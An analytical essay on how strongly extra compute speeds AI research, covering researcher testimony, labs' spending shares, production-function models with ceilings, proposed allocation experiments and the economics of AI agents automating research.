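If the elasticity stays at 0.7 at every scale, doubling the compute makes progress about 1.6 times as fast (2^0.7). If the elasticity were 0.5, ten times the compute would make progress only about three times as fast.

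The elasticity is also the marginal return divided by the average return. At 0.7, the next chip adds 70% as much as the average chip does. In the imaginary lab, the next 100 chips add 6 points and the average 100 add about 12, so the elasticity is roughly 0.5. On Douglas's guess, Gemini was getting more from its last chips, relative to its average chip, than that lab does. After a tenfold increase in compute, though, each additional chip would speed up progress only half as much as one does today.

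His phrasing was loose enough that the number could easily have been different.

| Speed with ten times the compute | Elasticity | Speed with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.30 | 1.2 times |
| 3 times | 0.48 | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 0.70 | 1.6 times |
| 8 times | 0.90 | 1.9 times |

Even if five is right, it describes the effect of a tenfold increase in compute, not of one more chip. Work on Gemini might have sped up in proportion to its compute until it was five times as fast, then got no faster because the team had run out of worthwhile experiments. The elasticity would have been 1 at first and 0 later, and the answer to Patel's question would still have been five.

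It is also unclear what Douglas meant by compute. Patel asked about chips for experiments, but Douglas answered about the whole program. If he meant ten times as much compute for everything, some of the extra speed would come from training bigger models and not from learning more. He also didn't say whether the team would stay the same size or have time to prepare. A team that got ten times as many chips without warning would waste many of them, but with notice it could write the software and plan the experiments.

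Douglas's guess is more useful than most of the testimony because he was doing the work himself and gave an answer specific enough to be wrong. He guessed that the benefit of more compute would be less than proportional, even though as a researcher he had some interest in getting more chips. But he said he had mostly worked on inference, with some pre-training research, so he may not have had the best view of the whole program. He was also chatting with a friend and had no time to think.

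Douglas argued that if engineering were the main limit, Google should be able to speed up Gemini by moving in hundreds or thousands of its other software engineers. He thought that compute, and taste in choosing what to try, held the team back more. His argument isn't conclusive, because coordinating a large team is what he called a very complex organisational problem, so adding engineers might fail even if chips were plentiful.

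Trenton Bricken, sitting beside him, limited the claim to Gemini. Bricken's interpretability team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, had more ideas than it could test and badly wanted more engineers. The benefit of extra compute probably differs a lot between teams, even within one lab, and an increase that made Gemini five times faster might have done little for Bricken's team.

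Patel then asked whether a lab so short of compute for research should shift some from final runs to experiments. Douglas said that every pre-training team tries to find the best balance. Big runs also teach researchers things they can't learn from small ones. So a high return on extra experiments doesn't show that a lab is running too few, since the chips might be just as valuable in the big run.

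### What spending on chips and staff implies

A lab's accounts offer a way to estimate the elasticity without asking anyone. The usual starting point is a formula that economists call a Cobb-Douglas production function (no relation to Sholto):

research = A × compute^a × staff^(1−a)

Here A stands for everything else that makes the lab productive, and a is the elasticity of research with respect to compute. If a is 0.7, then 1% more compute gives 0.7% more research and 1% more staff gives 0.3% more.

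Suppose such a lab spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on staff. Raising compute by 1% costs $0.6 million and adds 0.7% to research, or about 1.2% per million dollars. Raising staff by 1% costs $0.4 million and adds 0.3%, or 0.75% per million. The lab should therefore move money from staff to compute until another million buys the same amount of research either way, which happens at $70 million for compute and $30 million for staff. If a lab spends its money optimally, the share it spends on compute equals *a*.

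*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) also links compute's share of research spending to its role in producing new ideas, assuming the R&D sector is competitive. Published accounts now contain rough versions of the figures needed to apply this to the AI labs.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Staff | Compute's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75% |
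| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about $4.6 billion | at most $5.3 billion | at least 47% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | about $3.1 billion | 66% |

Epoch AI took the two Chinese companies' figures from their IPO documents. It estimated Anthropic's 2025 share at 59% from press reports, but the company's prospectus has since superseded that estimate. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses. Subtracting Epoch AI's $2.7 billion for serving leaves about $4.6 billion for R&D. Counting all of the remaining $5.3 billion in expenses as staff costs gives R&D compute a 47% share, which is a minimum because those expenses also include marketing and other non-staff costs.

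TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* gives personnel costs of $4.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and $1.7 billion for the third quarter, which leaves about $3.1 billion for the first half. The compute figure is Tom's Hardware's estimate.

All four staff figures include sales, management and accounting employees. If research staff account for half of Anthropic's personnel costs, compute's share in 2026 rises to 79%. But the personnel costs also leave out a lot of pay in shares, which Anthropic will record only when it goes public. It would have recorded another $2.9 billion if the offering had been completed by the end of June, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Adding all of that to costs for the first half of the year would reduce compute's share to 50%, which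 is too low because employees earned some of those shares earlier. Compute's share is plausibly between about a half and about four fifths, a range that includes Douglas's 0.7.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the formula assumes that doubling both compute and staff doubles the pace of research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a model in which progress may grow more slowly than total research effort, because parallel work can overlap. If doubling total effort makes progress only 1.6 times as fast, a lab that spends 70% on compute has an elasticity of about 0.5, and doubling its compute alone makes progress 1.4 times as fast. In this model, compute's share of spending is therefore an upper limit on the elasticity.

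A lab also can't always buy as much compute as it wants. If it wants to spend $70 million on compute and $30 million on staff but can get only half of the chips, an outsider sees $35 million and $30 million, and calculates compute's share of spending as 0.54 instead of 0.7. Anthropic may be in a similar position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand, so a lack of cash doesn't explain its compute shortage this autumn. It does have long-term compute contracts to pay for, which is a good reason not to spend the cash on whatever compute is available now.

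Competition for researchers distorts the figure in the other direction. A lab that raises its offers to attract new people may have to raise everyone else's pay too. It will then hire fewer people than their usefulness alone would justify, and compute's share of spending will overstate its elasticity. If hiring 1% more researchers raises the payroll by 1.5%, a lab that spends 70% on compute would have a true elasticity of about 0.61. This effect could be substantial after Meta's recruiting campaign and the raises OpenAI gave in response.

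R&D compute also covers more than experiments, and some of it produces a better model without making later research any faster.

Even without these problems, the share would describe only small changes around what a lab does now. Using it that way works for many formulas, not just Cobb-Douglas. Cobb-Douglas also assumes that the elasticity stays the same when compute doubles or grows tenfold. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of how easily compute replaces staff are both inconsistent with that assumption, in opposite directions. So Anthropic's spending in 2026 can't confirm Douglas's guess about a tenfold increase, even if both numbers are near 0.7.

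The most serious weakness of the calculation is that leaders set their spending according to how useful they believe compute is. If everyone in the industry overrates compute, every lab will spend too much on it, and the estimate will be too high. The spending shares are still better evidence than an interview, because the companies committed billions of dollars based on that belief. But the leaders who set the budgets and the researchers who guess at the returns share the same experience and talk to the same people, so if one group is wrong, the other may be too.

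### Whose word counts for what?

Executives have the best view of the whole lab, but also the strongest reason to say that more compute means more progress. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and a claim that the business will otherwise lose to its rivals. A company asking investors to finance such a plan can hardly say that its last few billion dollars of research compute did little. Its warnings are more credible because they work against its interest in raising money. Anthropic warns that its margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue to support it, so it expects that some of the extra compute could earn less than it costs for a while. This warning is about the marginal financial return to compute and doesn't show how much the extra compute helps research.

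Founders know their own ideas well, but a lab's refusal to fund one idea doesn't show that it needed more compute in total. Andrew Dai may be right that Google should have given his visual reasoning project chips. A project with no chips is at the left-hand edge of the table, where the gains are largest. The speech team's first 100 chips yield 10 points, while the last 100 in each team yield 8. A founder who never got that first batch has found a mistake in how the lab divided its chips, and another 10,000 chips at Google might all have gone to Gemini.

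A founder also has to persuade investors that a start-up can succeed with far fewer chips than Google has, so he has an interest in saying that the first few thousand chips matter a great deal and the next hundred thousand don't. This could be true, since returns can fall as compute grows, but he would probably say it even if it weren't.

People who lost an allocation contest know what they asked for and what they didn't get. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, could say which experiments it had to drop. But comparing the returns also requires judging what the winners did with the chips, which the team was much less able to do. People who lose are also likely to remember the winning project as worse than it was.

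The accounts lack testimony from the people who were given the most compute while they still had it. A team leader who admitted that his last 1,000 GPUs were adding little would probably lose them. Ioannis Antonoglou remembers having plenty of compute for AlphaGo, but he said so a decade later, when he no longer risked losing it. If people with too few chips complain while people with too many keep quiet, the accounts will overstate the return to compute even if everyone tells the truth.

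Executives and the people who quit their labs both say that compute is desperately scarce. Their agreement doesn't help confirm the claim, because their interests don't conflict over scarcity, even though they disagree about who should have got the chips. Scarcity helps executives raise money and defend refusing researchers' requests, and it gives those who left to found companies a respectable reason for leaving.

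Remarks are more telling when they go against the speaker's interests. Ilya Sutskever accepts that more compute helps to build the best system, though his start-up can't match the big labs' supply. Demis Hassabis had one of the largest supplies in the world, yet gave even odds that today's approach needs new breakthroughs as well as more compute. Pachocki conceded that a little of the compute he reserves could speed up many other projects. Together with Douglas's guess, these remarks support the view that more compute helps, but less than proportionally, and that the benefit depends heavily on which project gets the chips. The teams that were refused compute and the executives who refused them also agree that the choice of project matters, since ranking projects would be pointless if they all made equally good use of a GPU.

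None of this narrows the elasticity much. An elasticity of 0.3 and one of 0.8 both fit everything that these people have conceded.

### What would settle it?

A lab could test how much its teams value extra compute by offering each manager either 100 more GPUs for a month or the $144,000 they cost, to spend on engineers, data or anything else that helps the team. If most managers took the money, extra GPUs would be worth less to the teams than their price, even if the managers had said otherwise. If most took the GPUs, the lab should probably buy more or take some from whoever has them.

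This would measure the value to the team. To measure the value to the lab as a whole, the lab would have to hand out some chips at random. Suppose 40 teams each ask for 50% more compute, and the lab grants it to 20 of them by lottery for three months. A year later, it counts how many methods from each group went into a released model. The lottery removes the effect of lobbying, because persuasive leaders are as likely to lose as anyone else. With only 40 teams, though, one big discovery could dominate the result. Managers who trust their own judgement may also hate the idea.

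In the meantime, labs could learn from their existing records of which runs sat idle, which teams returned chips early and how long teams with good results waited for a larger test. If a team that got 30% more chips mostly repeated old runs with slightly different settings, its marginal return was low. Google could also compare the projects it reportedly paused in 2024 with similar ones that kept their chips.

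Outsiders may get a rough test in 2027 of whether extra compute is worth its price to Anthropic, which rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX. Tom's Hardware reports that the bill should reach about $3.1 billion a month when SpaceX delivers the full capacity, which it expects to do in December 2026. That is almost as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in an average month of the third quarter. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

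If a cancellation cut Anthropic's research compute by 30%, its research would slow by about 22% if the elasticity were 0.7, or about 10% if it were 0.3. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google, according to Epoch AI, and has its own AI lab, so the chips Anthropic lost might speed up another company's research.

The result would be hard to interpret. If Krishna Rao's reported minimum for model development exists, Anthropic would probably absorb much of the loss by cutting the compute that serves customers. It would also have three months to find other chips, and might cancel only because it had already found them. A lab's progress varies from quarter to quarter for many other reasons, so a gap of 12 percentage points could be impossible to detect unless Anthropic published how many experiments it ran and how much compute its newest methods saved.

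The first few months after a sudden cut could also make compute look more important than it is over several years. Researchers who lose 30% of their chips overnight have to abandon half-finished runs and need time to redesign the others. A lab that had always had 30% less would have built better tools for small experiments and hired different people.

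## What happens to the compute limit when AI agents do the research?

Chips will probably become scarcer for researchers as AI agents take over more of the work, because agents can prepare experiments much faster than a lab can run them. Research should still speed up, but nobody knows by how much. An interviewer asked five lab researchers how fast research would go with the same enormous increase in labour, and their guesses ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the normal pace.

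### Two new claims on the chips

A research agent is a trained model, so it uses chips for as long as it runs. It also writes and launches experiments, which need additional chips.

In the earlier example, 200 researchers who each prepare one small experiment a week use less than a quarter of their lab's 7.2 million GPU-hours a month. Suppose agents let each researcher prepare ten such experiments a week. Running them all would take about 17 million GPU-hours a month, more than twice what the lab has.

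The agents also use some of the computing budget. If each researcher's agents use $600 of computing a day, that is 300 GPU-hours at $2 each. Over a month, the agents take 1.8 million GPU-hours, a quarter of the total, which leaves enough for 2,700 experiments. The researchers prepare ten times as many experiments as before, but the lab runs only about three times as many.

The $600 comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about how the company's researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These figures are at customer prices, and a lab's own cost is lower. At Anthropic's ratio of nearly $7 in revenue for each dollar spent on serving customers, $600 of inference takes about 43 GPU-hours, and the agents in the example would use less than 4% of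 the budget. For now, the experiments that agents prepare probably use more of the compute supply than the agents themselves.

That could change quickly. An OpenAI chart described on Willison's blog (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the share itself, but it must have started at 1% or less to grow that much, so agents must have used very little of OpenAI's research compute at the beginning of the year.

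### What the labs reported in 2026

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described a company where writing code and running experiments takes almost no human time but still uses compute. Its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. But Anthropic says the bottleneck it has already hit is people reviewing code, not chips.

Anthropic explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how fast the whole can go. Suppose a project takes six weeks of human work and four weeks of waiting for experiments. If agents make the human work four times as fast, the project takes five and a half weeks instead of ten, which is only 1.8 times as fast. Even if the human work took no time, the project would still take four weeks.

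In a March poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent also estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. If AI systems one day design their own successors, the company expects the pace of AI development to depend entirely on how much compute those systems have and how quickly they find ways to use it better.

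Anthropic also described a project in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company said in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If each agent cost $22.50 an hour around the clock, the total would be about $490 million a month, or roughly 15% of Anthropic's average monthly compute spending in the third quarter. This estimate is very rough, because agents that fix ordinary software would cost less and agents that test ideas on large models would cost much more.

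Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that, according to the same post, safety work used 12% of the compute for AI-driven research, compared with 6% for all research and development. The share may be higher because safety researchers delegate more of their work to agents than other researchers do. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the 6% to 12% as safety monitoring, which would be different from safety research. Anthropic does have a system that checks each of its agents' actions before it takes effect. These checks presumably add to the compute the agents need, but the published shares don't show how much.

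OpenAI wrote in September that compute is "another gating factor for progress" and may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. By then, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI said its compute had also grown a great deal, so agents may not have caused the increase.

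On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, which freed a large block of chips. It reported that in the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the GPUs analysed. OpenAI's researchers evidently had other work waiting, as one would expect in a lab that doesn't charge teams for chips, but it is unclear how useful that work was.

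All these figures come from the labs, which each chose what to measure and when to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Neither lab has published how long experiments that were ready to run had to wait for chips, which would be the most useful figure here.

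### Five researchers and 900 times the labour

In March 2024, an interviewer asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee. Each copy would have the same abilities as the person it replaced but think 30 times as fast, so the company would have 900 times as much research labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports their answers.

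The interviewer asked how much faster a past project would have gone, then how long the company would need to make the progress that normally takes three, ten or 30 years. The interviewer also asked what the company would gain by prioritising its resources better, by giving idle GPUs to the right teams and moving staff between projects.

| Researcher | Normal time for some amount of progress, and time with 900 times the labour | Pace compared with normal | Gain from better prioritising |
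|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5 times; 2 to 2.5 times; 3 times | 20% |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 times | About the same as having no bugs, or 1.5 to 2 times |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 times | 10 to 100 times |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10 times; 2.5 to 3.3 times | "Doesn't matter very much" |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3 times; 5 to 10 times | 5% |

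Forethought, a research organisation, summarised the overall pace as 2 to 20 times normal. Researcher 1's answer for three years of progress was 1.5 times, which is below that range.

Most of the five said the main limit was the time it takes to run experiments. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so extra labour wouldn't speed things up enormously. They expected agents to help most with small experiments, where writing the code takes longer than running it. Large experiments have fewer bugs left after the smaller tests, so agents would save less time on them.

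The researchers disagreed about whether the speed-up would last. Researcher 4 expected an initial burst, with the first three years of progress taking less than four months and the next seven taking about three years. Researcher 5 expected the pace to increase. In one version of Researcher 5's answer, the first three years of progress take one year and all ten also take one year, which is impossible because it leaves no time for the last seven. These numbers are best read as impressions, and the researchers stressed how uncertain they were.

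The answers about prioritising are unusually direct testimony on how well labs ration compute. If Researcher 5 is right that perfect prioritising would speed up a project by only 5%, the labs' rankings and markets already work nearly as well as they could. A 20% speedup across a whole lab would have the same effect as 30% more compute, if the elasticity of 0.7 implied by Sholto Douglas's guess about Gemini is right.

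One researcher who expected little gain said that labs already use their GPUs very efficiently, especially in large experiments, and work hard at setting priorities. Another thought the gains could be large, because parts of a company pursue work of doubtful value and executives become information bottlenecks. But this researcher also suspected that most progress comes from a few exceptional experiments, which happen anyway. If so, a lab could waste many chips on mediocre projects without losing much progress, as long as the exceptional ones got the chips they needed. Andrew Dai and other founders complain about the opposite risk, that a lab refuses chips to the idea that would have mattered.

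Researcher 3's figure of up to 100 times is hard to believe for a whole lab, because it is five times the same person's estimate for everything combined. It makes more sense for a single project, which could finish much sooner with other teams' chips, although those teams would then have to wait.

The interviewer found all five people through existing contacts, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. One was glad to hear that others considered compute a bottleneck, because the alternative sounded "terrifying", so at least one interviewee seems to have learned what others had said, perhaps only at the end. The scenario also assumed extra compute for running the AI copies. A real lab would have to take that compute from somewhere, so the answers leave out one of the two ways agents strain the supply.

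### A formula with a ceiling

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function. Applied to AI research, it looks like this:

pace = [α × compute^ρ + (1 − α) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Pace, compute and labour all start at 1, which represents their current levels. The weight α measures how much compute matters compared with labour at that starting point, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, in which more labour always increases the pace and there is no ceiling. When ρ is negative, a shortage of either input limits how much the other can increase the pace.

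Suppose compute stays at 1, both weights are 0.5, and ρ is −0.2. As labour grows without limit, labour^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, which leaves 0.5^(−5), or 32. Research could therefore never go more than 32 times as fast as today, even with unlimited AI researchers.

| ρ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 times | No limit |
| −0.1 | 17 times | 1,024 times |
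| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.4 | 4.8 times | 5.7 times |
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |

The middle column uses the same increase in labour as the interviews, which allows a rough comparison between the researchers' answers and the formula. Researcher 4's tenfold pace over the first three years fits a ρ of −0.2, while Researcher 3's answer fits a value between −0.1 and 0. The other three gave short-term answers of 1.5 to 3.3 times, which imply a much tighter limit, with ρ below −0.5. The comparison isn't exact, partly because the formula leaves out the fact that ideas get harder to find as research advances.

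The ceiling also depends on the weights. If compute's weight is 0.7, in line with Douglas's guess, and labour's is 0.3, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 is about 6 instead of 32. Running the agents also lowers the ceiling. If a lab uses a fifth of its fixed supply of chips to run agents, its experiments get only 0.8 units of compute, and a ceiling of 32 falls to about 26.

### Why Davidson expects a weak limit

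Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, used this formula in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which examines whether AI could keep improving its own software at an accelerating pace without new hardware. Epoch AI had argued that compute would soon stop such a process. It cited an estimate for US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4, and said that nobody had a good estimate for AI research. Davidson reports that economists' estimates for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, and he thinks the value for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

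He first distrusts the borrowed numbers because they are hard to measure and usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. An explosion of AI labour would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also describe what happens when a company hires more workers, not when its workers become smarter or think faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at the company were as good as its best one.

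This is a good argument for being unsure about ρ, but it doesn't show that the limit is weak. ρ could also be lower than it is in manufacturing. The best researchers may owe some of their advantage to the compute they get, and if everyone were that good, they would all be competing for the same chips.

Davidson also argues that companies adapt. Estimates that cover longer periods tend to find higher values of ρ, perhaps because it takes time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AI researchers might need days or weeks where people need years. In an extreme case, he notes, AI systems could work through a neural network's mathematics in their own reasoning instead of running an experiment. He admits that this isn't practical. It also wouldn't save chips, because the AI systems would need chips to do that reasoning.

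His most important point about compute is that research needs experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment takes. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a lab can run twice as many experiments with models of that ability on the same chips. The number of experiments would then rise along with research labour, even without new chips.

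A sceptic would reply that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest training runs. If a test needs 1% of a lab's compute, the lab can run only 100 of them, however good its algorithms are. Davidson answers that the number of such near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. He says that progress in algorithms should have slowed if these experiments were essential, but that it did not slow.

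His answer shows that near-frontier experiments haven't been a hard limit so far. But the number of researchers and the compute for smaller tests both grew quickly over the same period, which may have made up for the loss. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Hans Gundlach and others estimated that algorithms for the first stage of training had improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If many improvements help only in large models, a lab whose compute stopped growing would gain less from each new algorithm, however many its agents found.

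Davidson also finds it hard to believe that research with unlimited labour would go less than ten times as fast, since that labour could, for example, design better experiments, stop failures early and improve every part of the software. But he and the sceptics disagree about how much these things would help, so his intuition can't settle the question. Four of Forethought's five interviewees gave at least one answer below ten times, though they were imagining 900 times the labour at ordinary human ability, whereas Davidson has unlimited superintelligent labour in mind.

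Finally, he thinks AI can improve in several ways, and it is enough for one of them to avoid the compute limit. One interviewee mentioned fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a task. It takes little compute and is limited more by a shortage of talent than of chips, so agents could produce many specialised models. It is unclear how far a lab can get with such methods before it needs a larger base model.

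Davidson expects the compute limit to be weaker than Epoch AI does, but he gives only a 10% to 40% chance that AI software will improve enough in less than a year to match a 100,000-fold increase in training compute, with no new hardware. He calls his work a rough research note and says he could imagine changing his mind.

### Can the labs' own data settle it?

Whitfill and Wu's 2025 study tried to estimate how easily AI labs can replace researchers with chips, instead of borrowing an estimate from factories. The method relies on price changes. When researchers become more expensive relative to chips, a lab that can easily make the swap will shift its spending towards chips, while a lab that needs both in fixed proportions can't.

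Whitfill and Wu got opposite results from two versions of the model. When they counted all research compute, labour could easily replace compute, which implies no ceiling. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour could hardly replace compute at all, and the ceiling was very low. The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments are good enough, which Davidson and the sceptics also disagree about. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with seven others, calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

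Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or more compute. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

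They set the first number at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They set the third at 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, rise with training compute. The second number must then be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

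To estimate the current value, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of the earlier period hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which comes to about 9% per point, well below 15%. The authors consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so the true value may be even lower. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the latest models to add more per point than earlier ones.

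The threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests. The paper also lists a 2026 estimate that algorithms, counting every stage of training, improve tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. If algorithms instead improve threefold a year but research effort has been growing fivefold, perhaps because labs are running many more agents, the threshold rises to about 23%.

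A shortage of compute could also weaken the feedback after it has begun. If a lab has plenty of agents but few chips for experiments, a more capable agent adds less to research than it would have before. The authors expect progress could come in spurts for a similar reason. Agents may quickly improve the parts of training that take little compute to test, such as the code that runs on the chips, and then stall on parts that need large experiments. Gains from faster code are limited, since code that runs at 50% of a chip's maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

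The calculation holds compute fixed, but agents can also help a lab get more of it. One of the Forethought interviewees expected companies to use some of their agents to earn money for chips. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out of their main calculation, partly because they expect it to take longer. The long waits for new data centres support that expectation.

The authors found no data on how much labs spend on inference for research, and ask the labs to publish it. They would also like labs to randomly vary how much labour each team gets, as well as how much experimental compute. Varying labour would be expensive with human researchers but cheaper with AI. The lottery described earlier could double some teams' agent budgets and other teams' experiment budgets. If the extra agents mostly produced longer queues while the extra chips produced results, compute would be the tighter limit.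 An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. They might exaggerate, as they do when they ask for GPUs, but they would have less reason to if their answers didn't affect what they received.
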